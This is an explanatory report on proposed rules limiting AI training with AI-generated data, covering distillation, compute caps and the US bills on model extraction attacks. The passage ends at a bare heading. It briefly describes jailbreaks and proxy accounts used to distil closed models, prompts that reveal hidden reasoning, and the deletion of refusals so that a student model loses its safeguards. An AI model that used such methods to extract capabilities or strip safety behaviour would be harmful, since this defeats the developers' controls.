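# Rules on training AI models with AI-generated data: total bans, narrower limits and their enforcement

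## How AI-generated data is used in training and what a rule could restrict

AI-generated data is text, code, images or other material that an AI model has produced. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train new models on large amounts of it alongside text that people wrote. They call it synthetic data when they make it for that purpose. The AI-generated data can come from the developer's own models, a competitor's models or the model being trained. Governments, including the United States Congress, have begun to consider limits on the practice, mainly because a developer can use a strong model's outputs to gain abilities it did not build itself. The effect of a limit would depend on the stage of training in which the data is used.

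### Pretraining and post-training

A language model predicts what comes next in a text using millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model processes text, often trillions of tokens and much of it from the web, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training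 teaches it to do both. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-token procedure on a much smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a checker scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The leading companies publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, released all the data behind its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, then post-training. Training the larger model took about 56 days, including nine days of post-training. The pretraining text is mostly natural. AI-generated material is added in midtraining, and models wrote nearly all the answers that Olmo 3 learns from in post-training.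 Olmo 3 is a year old and much less capable than the strongest systems, so its proportions may not hold for them.

### Six ways in

The largest documented use by volume is rewriting web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes giving a generator model web pages and a prompt that asks for a new version of each page, for instance as teaching material. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, holds 486 billion tokens. Commercial efforts are bigger. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the US company Arcee AI. That is more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rephrased web text. Most of the facts in rephrased text should come from the original page, while the generator supplies the wording and order and sometimes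 introduces mistakes.

Developers also have models write exercises and solutions. For one midtraining set, the Olmo team took existing mathematics and programming problems, added notes on difficulty and common pitfalls, and prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to write out the reasoning. For another, Python programs generated the problems and checked the answers, and the OpenAI models wrote only the reasoning. The problems in this second set are synthetic data, but no AI model produced them, so a rule on AI-generated data would cover only the reasoning.

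Training a model to use tools requires longer records. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella in Leiden this weekend. One model invents the request and the available tools, a second calls a simulated weather service and answers, and a third checks that the call and the answer are consistent. Only records that pass this check go into the training data.

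Developers can also use such material in pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model pretrained entirely on synthetic data that included instruction-following and answer formats from the start. A rule that covered only post-training would not apply to that model.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the US Senate that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does to make its Gemini Flash models (Toner, 2026). Today the word often just means prompting one model for outputs and using them as another's training data, so it overlaps heavily with exercise writing. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has about 2.3 million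 examples, many with reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A closed model is available only through its owner's service. For one set of coding problems, the Olmo team generated up to 16 solutions to each problem and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

A model's judgements can also shape training, even when its text isn't used as an example to imitate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes an early method in which the model first critiques and revises its own responses against a list of written principles. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with an AI instead of human raters choosing the less harmful answer. The Olmo team did without a judge. They paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers to the same prompts from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, assumed that the larger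 model's were better, and trained Olmo 3 to prefer them, using 200,000 prompts. At that stage, further training to imitate the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but the contrast between good and bad answers still helped. Developers also use models to remove duplicates and errors from human text. The AI output is then a decision to keep or drop a page, and a rule would have to state whether that counts as AI-generated data.

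In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. If it writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and a checker scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong one 0, two correct answers give an average of 0.25. Olmo 3's method subtracts that average from each score, so the correct answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The training step then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. The Olmo 3 team ran this on about 100,000 prompts. Simple programs checked the mathematics, code and instruction-following, while a Qwen model graded general chat.

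Self-generated data and distillation also overlap. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates an answer and a teacher model scores it token by token, which corrects the student's own mistakes. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek combined more than ten teachers in this way for its V4 model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant in which the best teacher for a given domain is sometimes the student model itself. A rule that exempted self-generated data but restricted distillation would need to specify whether these cases are exempt or restricted.

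The last route is accidental. Developers collect web pages for pretraining, and many of those pages now contain AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrects for the known errors of AI-text detectors. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked. These figures count pages, including those that a person wrote and a model revised, so they do not measure the share of words that came from a model. Still, a developer that never uses a model to generate training data will train on AI-generated data unless it filters web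 pages very well or uses only old ones.

### What passes from teacher to student

In a simple case of distillation, a developer sends a teacher model the prompt "Pens come in packs of 12. A school needs 150 pens. How many packs must it buy?" The teacher returns "150 ÷ 12 = 12.5. The school cannot buy half a pack, so round up. Answer: 13." The developer stores the prompt and response as one training example.

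In the training step, the student receives the prompt and the first part of the answer and outputs probabilities for the next token. After "so round", a weak student might give "down" 60% and "up" 20%. The stored token is "up". The loss, which measures the student's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The procedure then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make "up" more likely in this context; at 30% the loss would be about 1.20. The same calculation runs at every token of the answer. Over thousands of examples with other numbers and settings, the student should get better at rounding up, even in questions about things no example mentioned, such as buses or boxes. The student never receives the teacher's weights. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, though it lets a developer speed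 up or skip some phases of building its own.

The student can learn more from a prompt when the developer gets the teacher's reasoning steps as well as its final answer. If the developer gets only the answer, "13", the student trains on just a token or two and can reach 13 by a bad method. Including the reasoning makes every intermediate token a training target, including those for the step of rounding up.

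Output probabilities give the student the most information. After "so round", the teacher might give "up" 90%, "to" 8% and "down" 2%. The student can learn from these figures that "to" would also have been acceptable and "down" a mistake, while the text alone shows only that "up" came next. The usual loss for this kind of training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up q(v) × ln(q(v)/p(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when only text is available, q becomes 1 for the token the teacher produced and 0 for all the others. The sum then reduces to −ln p, the loss in the pen example, so training on text is the same procedure with less information from the teacher.

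Outsiders can get final answers from any model they have access to. Full probabilities are normally available only to the model's owner and to people who run a downloaded open-weight model, since closed services usually return text. Access to reasoning steps varies by model. Open-weight reasoning models show them, which is how the Olmo team could use DeepSeek R1. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, many US developers of closed models hide the internal reasoning, but crafted prompts can still make some systems reveal it. Hiding it makes distillation less informative but doesn't stop it, since customers can also ask for a worked solution, as in the pen example and the Olmo team's prompts to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

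### How far a rule could reach

From the widest to the narrowest, a rule could cover:

1. All AI-generated data. A total ban would catch all six uses, including accidental web text and reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.
2. Outputs of other developers' models. This would catch distillation from an outside teacher, any rewriting, exercise writing or grading by someone else's model, and most AI text from the web, but not a company's use of its own models.
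3. Outputs of models above some threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a test score. This would catch any of the six uses when the source model is strong enough, so it would spare rewriting by a small model and catch a frontier company's reinforcement learning on its own model's answers.
4. Outputs that a developer obtained improperly. An access rule would catch distillation, rewriting, exercise writing and AI feedback where the developer used fraud, evaded access controls or broke the provider's terms, and would normally leave self-generated data and accidental web text alone.
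5. Outputs that carry listed capabilities. A capability rule would catch any of the six uses, but only where the data transfers an ability on the list, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, whoever owns the source model.

The scopes are ordered roughly by how much data they cover, but the narrower ones do not all fall within the wider ones. A company that trains a small model on its own large model's knowledge of pathogens could break a capability rule without breaking an access rule. Using fake accounts to collect a rival's answers about tax law would break an access rule but not a capability rule.

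The effect of a rule on Olmo 3 would depend heavily on its scope. A total ban would remove nearly all of the model's post-training. A rule against training on the outputs of other developers' models would do the same, except that it would allow the reinforcement learning scored by simple programs. A capability rule would probably not affect the training on school mathematics and everyday coding. An access rule would cause little difficulty over the open-weight teacher models as long as the team followed their licences, while use of the OpenAI outputs would depend on the terms of service. CNAS cites Olmo 3 as a legitimate case of distillation.

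The scope of an access rule depends heavily on whether it covers breaches of those terms. The definition of unauthorized access that CNAS proposes covers false credentials and the evasion of technical, geographic and identity checks, as well as contractual controls. Most commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, as van Duijn and colleagues note. If breaching those terms is enough to break the law, each provider decides part of what the law prohibits. A rule limited to fraud and evasion would be narrower and leave ordinary contract disputes to the civil courts.

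### Three aims

One reason people want such rules is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly push the most advanced models further, but it can speed the spread of their abilities, even when those models are closed. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, which suggests that a cap on volume alone would be a weak safeguard. This aim favors a capability rule, or a threshold as a rough substitute for one. It hardly matters who owns the teacher, because a model that learns to help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it learned from the developer's own model.

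A second aim is to protect developers' investment or a country's lead. Toner treats distillation as one of several threats to US companies' intellectual property, alongside hacking and insider theft. CNAS is concerned about the national lead, because outputs from US models let Chinese developers advance faster than they could alone and use less of their limited computing power. The content of the data matters less for this aim, since skill at routine programming is commercially valuable but not especially dangerous. An access rule therefore suits this aim, but CNAS's account shows a gap in it. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can freely distil from its models, and they may not have broken anyone's access controls. The wider rule on other developers' models would cover them, at least on paper.

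The third aim is data quality. The law professor Peter Lee (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI*, sees synthetic data as a way around the cost, privacy and copyright problems of real-world data, but warns that poor synthetic data can make models worse. The extreme case is model collapse, in which successive models lose quality and diversity because they train on earlier models' outputs without enough human data. This problem is the same whoever owns the source model and however the developer got access to it. It therefore gives a reason for the widest scope, covering all AI-generated data, and especially web text that nobody has checked. But the standard remedy, according to van Duijn and colleagues, is to keep real human data in the mix, which a rule could require without banning AI-generated data.

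## The case for prohibiting all AI-generated training data

No government or major organisation appears to have proposed a total ban on AI-generated training data. The closest proposals are drafts that would halt or cap advanced AI by limiting computing power or capabilities rather than training data. A total ban is mainly useful as an extreme against which to compare narrower rules. Each narrower rule protects less but has smaller drawbacks, and that trade-off is hard to judge without knowing what a total ban would protect.

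Several groups have made parts of the case, but none of them concludes that developers should stop training on AI output altogether. Researchers who want to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) worry that developers could get around limits on training compute. A group of lawyers and AI researchers wants to preserve human-written data, and others are concerned about dangerous material in synthetic data. The politicians who want the most drastic limits don't call for a total ban on training with AI output either. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but the official summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention AI-generated training data.

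### A line instead of a list

A capability rule needs a list of abilities and a way to tell whether a dataset transfers one of them, and a developer can dispute both. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 AI-written answers about failed laboratory experiments. The company says the answers teach general biology, but the regulator suspects they teach weapons work. Under a total ban, the regulator would only have to determine whether a model wrote the answers.

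In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, make a similar argument for limits on compute. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, so they settle for compute, which is easier to define and measure. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as an example of a numerical limit that avoids disputes over wording.

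A total ban would also spare the regulator from judging content. This matters if harmless-looking data can carry unwanted traits from the model that generated it to the model trained on it, because a filter that searches for dangerous topics would miss them. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, note that some capabilities may not trace back to specific training examples. Their main worry about synthetic data is that unregulated models could generate material that gives other models dangerous abilities. They add that even a regulated developer's model could do this before its safety training. They recommend filtering datasets, reporting them to an outside evaluator and securing the algorithms that generate them. If the traits are invisible in the text, filtering would be the weakest of these measures, which would strengthen the case for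 a ban.

### How a small model could get around a compute cap

The compute argument is the most concrete of the four. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps). It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

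Under the cap, people could keep using the models they already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and think it infeasible to stop people from using those with public weights. Strong models would therefore still be available as teachers, but the draft has no article on distillation or synthetic data.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens and text generation at 2 × parameters × tokens. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens before the treaty, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. After the treaty, it generates 1 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters, which trains on those and 14 trillion tokens of other text. Whether the student exceeds the cap depends on which of these computations the rule counts.

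| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Multiple of the 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 9 × 10^23 | 0.9 |
| Plus the teacher's writing | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Plus the teacher's training | 3.11 × 10^25 | 31 |

Most existing rules would stop at the first row. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, explains that current policies typically count only the student's run, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. (The EU's AI Act does count the generation of synthetic data.)

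The student's likely capability is less clear. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. In this case, 3% of the teacher's compute is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. But DistilBERT was only 40% smaller than its teacher, while the student here is 90% smaller, so it would probably lose much more capability. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain level of compute. Both conditions would hold under the treaty, because teachers would already exist and students would have small compute budgets.

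Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less computation. Training an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on 1,000 worked answers from a stronger model, each 10,000 tokens long, takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP for one pass, less than a thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins. A developer could use about 1.7 million such answers before reaching that level. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that it could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

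In these examples the student at most matches a teacher that people can already use. For an agreement aimed at superintelligence, the bigger danger is a student that overtakes its teacher. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument about how this could happen. A model uses a lot of compute on each problem to produce better answers than it would give quickly, and the developer trains a new model of similar size on those answers. Repeating this process with each new model could keep every training run under the cap.

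The evidence that this cycle would defeat a cap is circumstantial. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the analysis during a MIRI fellowship, found that longer thinking brings diminishing returns and eventually stops helping. He also found that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires roughly 25 times as much compute for thinking. But the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a given score has been falling about 73-fold a year, so the good answers that the cycle needs are getting much cheaper. No one can tell from public data whether companies are already running such a cycle. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that compute thresholds remain useful but that this problem is unsolved.

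### Counting or licensing the teacher

A total ban would close these gaps in theory, but narrower changes might too. The simplest is to count the compute that the teacher spends on writing toward the student's total. In the table, this puts the student just over the cap. If the developer cuts the teacher's output from 1 trillion to 400 billion tokens and replaces the rest with human text, the total drops to 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP and the run is legal again. Counting the writing would limit Ord's cycle more, because there the developer has to spend a lot of compute on thinking for each answer.

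Counting the teacher's training compute as well would prohibit the student outright, but the full amount would have to count toward each student's total. If 1,000 students split the teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP, each total would rise by only 3 × 10^22, which would hardly matter. The rule would also need an exception for stray AI text in web pages. Otherwise, almost any developer that uses recent web data would have to count the training compute of dozens of large models. With both adjustments, the rule would amount to a ban on deliberately training with the outputs of models above the cap, which is much narrower than a total ban. Developers could still use small models to rephrase web pages. Those models can't pass on abilities from above the cap unless they learned them from a bigger model.

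Another option is to regulate the teacher, the model that generates the training data. A licence could require the owner of a closed model to check its customers and refuse to supply training data. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can generate the data privately. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would address this by prohibiting anyone from developing, possessing or using a system above 10^24 FLOP. Like the MIRI draft, it has no provision on distillation or synthetic data, but it would hardly need one, since no large teacher could legally exist. However, people would lose the services they now get from such models, and Scher and colleagues want to keep those services.

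The MIRI draft treaty may already offer a good enough alternative to a total ban. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and developers would have to show inspectors all their training data and code before starting. The draft names "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, so the treaty's technical body could presumably leave distillation off the list. It could also lower the thresholds if tests showed that small models were gaining too much from large ones. Neither power would cover the fine-tuning run of 6 × 10^18 FLOP. A total ban would make that run illegal, but the treaty's inspectors wouldn't detect it.

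So the compute argument supports restricting the outputs of models above the cap and counting the compute used to generate data. It gives little support to banning other AI-generated data.

### Human writing as a shared resource

The remaining argument concerns the stock of human text. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare data from before 2022 to steel from before 1945. Steel made later picked up traces of radioactivity from nuclear explosions, so manufacturers of sensitive instruments sought out older steel. Similarly, AI text has spread through the web since 2022, and developers who want to avoid model collapse may come to depend on older archives. Established companies hold many of the best archives, including years of email, messages and stored images that newcomers can't go back and collect.

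Burden and colleagues would require holders of large uncontaminated datasets to share them with anyone who has a demonstrable need, in return for reasonable compensation. A "data trustee" would store surviving data from before 2022 and keep adding material that it can verify as human. They suggest a global fund to collect royalties when developers train on the data. They also want dominant AI platforms to host competitors' models, so that newcomers can gather human feedback. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content is, in their view, a step in the right direction. They don't ask for a ban on synthetic training data, and it isn't obvious that a ban would further their aims.

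People contaminate the web by publishing AI text, and a rule on training wouldn't stop them. Such a rule might raise the price developers pay for new human writing, which could encourage more of it. But it would also make old archives more valuable, which would strengthen the companies that own them. Without the access duties, a total ban could therefore worsen the inequality that Burden and colleagues describe. Those duties would let developers get human data whether or not they also used synthetic data.

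### What counts as "AI-generated"

A total ban is simple only if people can agree on what it covers. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. If a ban used that definition, an essay could count as AI-generated because its author accepted a spelling correction.

A ban could define AI-generated text by who chose the words or by who supplied the content. When a model translates a novel or rephrases a web page, it chooses every word, but a person supplied the content. Both kinds of text are very common. A definition based on words would ban them, while one based on content would allow them, including the trillions of rephrased tokens in Trinity Large's training data.

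Supporters of a ban would probably have to accept some exemptions, such as these:

| Material | Problem under a literal ban | Possible exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | One corrected comma could make a person's essay AI-generated | Human text in which a model changed only spelling and grammar |
| Machine translation | Languages with little written text would lose useful data | Translations stored with a human-written original |
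| Code completion | Code archives usually don't record which lines a model suggested | Code from before a set date, or with a log of suggestions |
| Simulator output | A broad definition of AI could cover a chess engine | Output of programs that have no learned parameters |
| Self-generated data | Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers would end | Answers scored by people or simple programs, with the compute counted |

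Developers could dispute what each exemption covers. A developer could translate an English page into French and back, then present the resulting paraphrase as a translation. Burden and colleagues point out that dates on code and text are easy to change. A model could write a simulator that itself has no learned parameters. Epoch AI describes a related case, in which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used models to create whole training environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. The model being trained in such an environment learns from its own attempts, but other models designed the tasks. A regulator would need rules for all these cases, and the rules would start to resemble the list that a total ban was supposed to avoid.

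A few of the exemptions are fairly safe. Spelling corrections carry almost nothing from teacher to student, and it is usually clear whether a program has learned parameters. The exemption for self-generated data is more difficult. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with simple checkers to train models for mathematics and code, so a ban without this exemption would severely disrupt that work. But a model that learns from its own best answers is very close to Ord's cycle. The MIRI draft deals with this by counting reinforcement learning and self-play as training, subject to the same caps as other training. Supporters of a total ban could do the same, but they would then be relying on the compute limit rather than the ban to control the case that worries them most.

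## The case for restricting how the data is obtained

Under an access rule, distillation stays legal, and regulators look only at how the developer got the outputs. US policy now takes this approach. On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distil leading US models. Asia Times reported that he said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which conceal the real customer, and jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

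The memorandum, which bans nothing, commits the administration to sharing information with US developers, working with them on defences and exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, points out that Kratsios also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, such as building open-weight models. His objection was to taking outputs covertly. In July a top White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of covertly taking outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

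On this view, whether a training run is legitimate depends on permission. CNAS gives the example of OpenAI, which offers tools that let business customers train custom models on its models' outputs. A developer that collected the same outputs through false accounts would be doing something wrong. In an earlier memo with the same main title, IAPS's test is whether a developer intends to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms, without making the provider's investments in research, computing power or safety. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation is narrower, covering only extraction at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary or developers under its jurisdiction or direction.

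### Investment, national security and lost safeguards

One argument for restrictions is that developers will spend less on research if rivals can get some of the results by paying only for access to a model. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Representative Pat Harrigan argues that China could stay six to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5 to 10% as much, then overtake it when its AI market falters (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

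Harrigan's percentages are a politician's estimate, and Kratsios wrote that the copies don't match the original's full performance. But a copy can take sales without being as good as the original. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports Kratsios's concern that foreign products could look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The argument is somewhat awkward for the companies it would protect because, as Johnson notes, media organisations and artists are suing US developers for training on their work without permission or payment.

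The national security argument starts from the fact that US companies guard their models' weights against theft, but distillation needs only the models' answers. CNAS points out that China's security services already use models from DeepSeek and other developers. One army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. CNAS also fears that better models would help the Chinese hacking groups that have broken into US infrastructure and telecommunications networks. This is good evidence that the Chinese military would use stronger models, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to those models' strength. Three US security agencies issued their own warning in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

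Distillation may also weaken US controls on exports of advanced AI chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the House bill on the subject, calls it a loophole that lets Chinese developers distil closed US models instead of training their own from scratch. But IAPS, citing Anthropic, notes that distillation at scale still takes a lot of computing power, so the chip controls limit it too.

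Kratsios also warned that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Suppose a closed model refuses 4,000 of a developer's 10,000 questions about attacking computer networks. The developer can easily delete the refusals and train a student model on the 6,000 answers. The student gains some of the closed model's skill but gets no examples of when to refuse. But a customer with permission could delete the refusals just as easily. An access rule would protect safeguards only if owners vetted the customers they authorised, or made them keep the refusals.

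### What the BLADE Act would count as an attack

Four senators from both parties, led by Bill Hagerty, have drafted a legal definition in the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. They introduced it as S. 5252 on August 5, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. The bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

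1. The extraction gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions. The access controls can be technical, contractual or of some other kind.
2. The person uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
3. The extraction breaches the owner's terms, and those terms specifically prohibit using outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model.

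A developer in Shanghai who hides their location to use a service that excludes China would meet the condition on access controls. A developer who rents accounts opened in strangers' names would meet the condition on credentials. A developer in Toronto who registers under their real name, pays for the service and trains a rival model on its answers would meet only the condition on terms, and only if the terms forbid that training.

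Sharing a password or paying late wouldn't meet the condition on terms, because neither breaks a rule against training. But the condition on access controls includes "contractual" ones, so a developer might meet it by breaking a contract that limits who can use an account or where. Keeping private contracts out of the definition would therefore require amending both conditions.

The definition has no minimum scale, despite the words "Large-scale" in the bill's title, so even two hundred answers could qualify. It also doesn't define "capabilities". The bill's opening statement gives weights, architectures and "other technical characteristics" as examples, but a distilled student gets none of these directly. The rest of the bill is plainly about outputs, so officials would probably read the word broadly, but an accused company could dispute this.

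### Inferring the purpose

Training takes place on the developer's own computers, where the provider can't observe it. The BLADE Act would therefore let officials infer the purpose from "the totality of circumstances", and it names four:

- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the extraction;
- its concentration on specific capabilities;
- the coordinated use of multiple accounts;
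- a correlation with the development timeline of another AI model.

Suppose 300 accounts send 2 million programming questions, all built from the same template, in the two months before a company releases a coding model. All four circumstances are present, and training is by far the most likely explanation. But a firm that tests coding assistants might send each new model 100,000 programming problems, spread over ten accounts to stay within usage limits. Three of the circumstances would clearly be present, and the fourth could be present by coincidence, because developers release models so often. The bill gives no weights or thresholds for telling these cases apart. Officials could also consider other evidence, and CNAS suggests account age, payment method and signs that the traffic runs through anonymising services.

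The inference covers only the purpose. Officials would still have to show that the extraction was unauthorized and met one of the conditions. If a developer used false credentials, there would be separate evidence of that. But if the testing firm had a genuine account and officials inferred that it was really training a model, they could also conclude that it broke a term against such training. The same circumstantial evidence would then support nearly the whole case, even though this is the conduct that looks least like fraud.

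### Whose models and which developers

The bill's definition excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorization. OpenAI's customers therefore fall outside it when they use the company's distillation tools according to the rules for those tools. A Chinese company with the owner's permission would also fall outside it, although export controls or other laws might still apply.

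The teacher must be a closed model with a US owner. The owner must keep the weights or similar technical information private, set terms for using the model, and provide access through an interface it controls. The definition excludes outputs from open-weight models and from closed models with European or Chinese owners.

The bill imposes consequences only on foreign persons. A US startup that broke OpenAI's terms could meet the bill's definition of a model extraction attack but would face no penalty under it, so OpenAI would have to rely on its contract or other laws. The same applies to a Chinese company's US subsidiary, because any company organised under US law counts as a US person. The government could still act against a foreign parent that directed the work.

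The bill's "persons of concern" include anyone based in, or controlled from, China, Russia or certain other countries that the Commerce Department may designate. They also include any foreign person, wherever located, who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack. A startup in Paris or Seoul that trained on a US model's outputs in violation of that model's terms would be included.

### The House bill

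Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the House version, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), on April 15. Its definition has the same three conditions and exclusion, and largely the same four circumstances, but a few differences in wording could matter.

| | BLADE Act (S. 5252) | H.R. 8283 |
|---|---|---|
| What must meet a condition | "such extraction" | "such querying" |
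| Whose ban on training counts | The owner's | The owner's or an authorized provider's |
| Who identifies attackers | Commerce Department | State Department at first, Commerce after a committee amendment |
| Sanctions | Mandatory, with a presidential waiver | Discretionary |

Querying a model means sending it prompts. If a broker collects a model's answers through false accounts and sells them to a developer, the developer has arguably extracted the model's capabilities without querying it, so the Senate wording is more likely to cover the purchase. That wording might also cover a hacker who steals the model's weights, though the drafters clearly had mainly distillation in mind.

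The House bill covers a wider range of contract terms than the Senate bill. Amazon and other cloud companies offer closed models to their own customers, and breaching a cloud company's ban on training could fall under the House bill. Under the Senate bill, the ban has to come from the model's owner. A developer using Claude through Amazon could therefore fall under only the House bill if Amazon wrote the ban.

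Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on April 22. In June Huizenga tried to attach its text to the annual defence bill through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which replaced the State Department with the Commerce Department. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defence bill in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The BLADE Act had not moved past introduction by late August, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker.

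Congress hasn't settled on a definition either. In October Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would leave the definition to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Johnson, NIST would have to distinguish a distillation attack from the ordinary sharing around open models. It would then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A developer in Paris could be an attacker under the BLADE Act, but the NIST standards would address its attacks only if it had ties to one of those countries or NIST's director designated it.

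### Dangerous but permitted, harmless but forbidden

Under both definitions, the content of the data matters only as a clue to purpose. If a foreign company used an open-weight model's answers about pathogens to train a smaller model that can help make a biological weapon, that would not be a model extraction attack. Nor would it be one if the company used a closed US model with the owner's permission. But both bills would cover a university group in Brazil that trained a Portuguese grammar tutor on 2,000 answers from a closed US model whose terms forbid all training on its answers.

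This isn't a serious flaw if the main goal is to protect investment, since owners can decide which uses threaten their business. It is a bigger problem for the national security argument. Controls on named companies also can't easily stop other Chinese developers from learning from the copies, according to an analysis that Just Security cites.

### Private terms and federal sanctions

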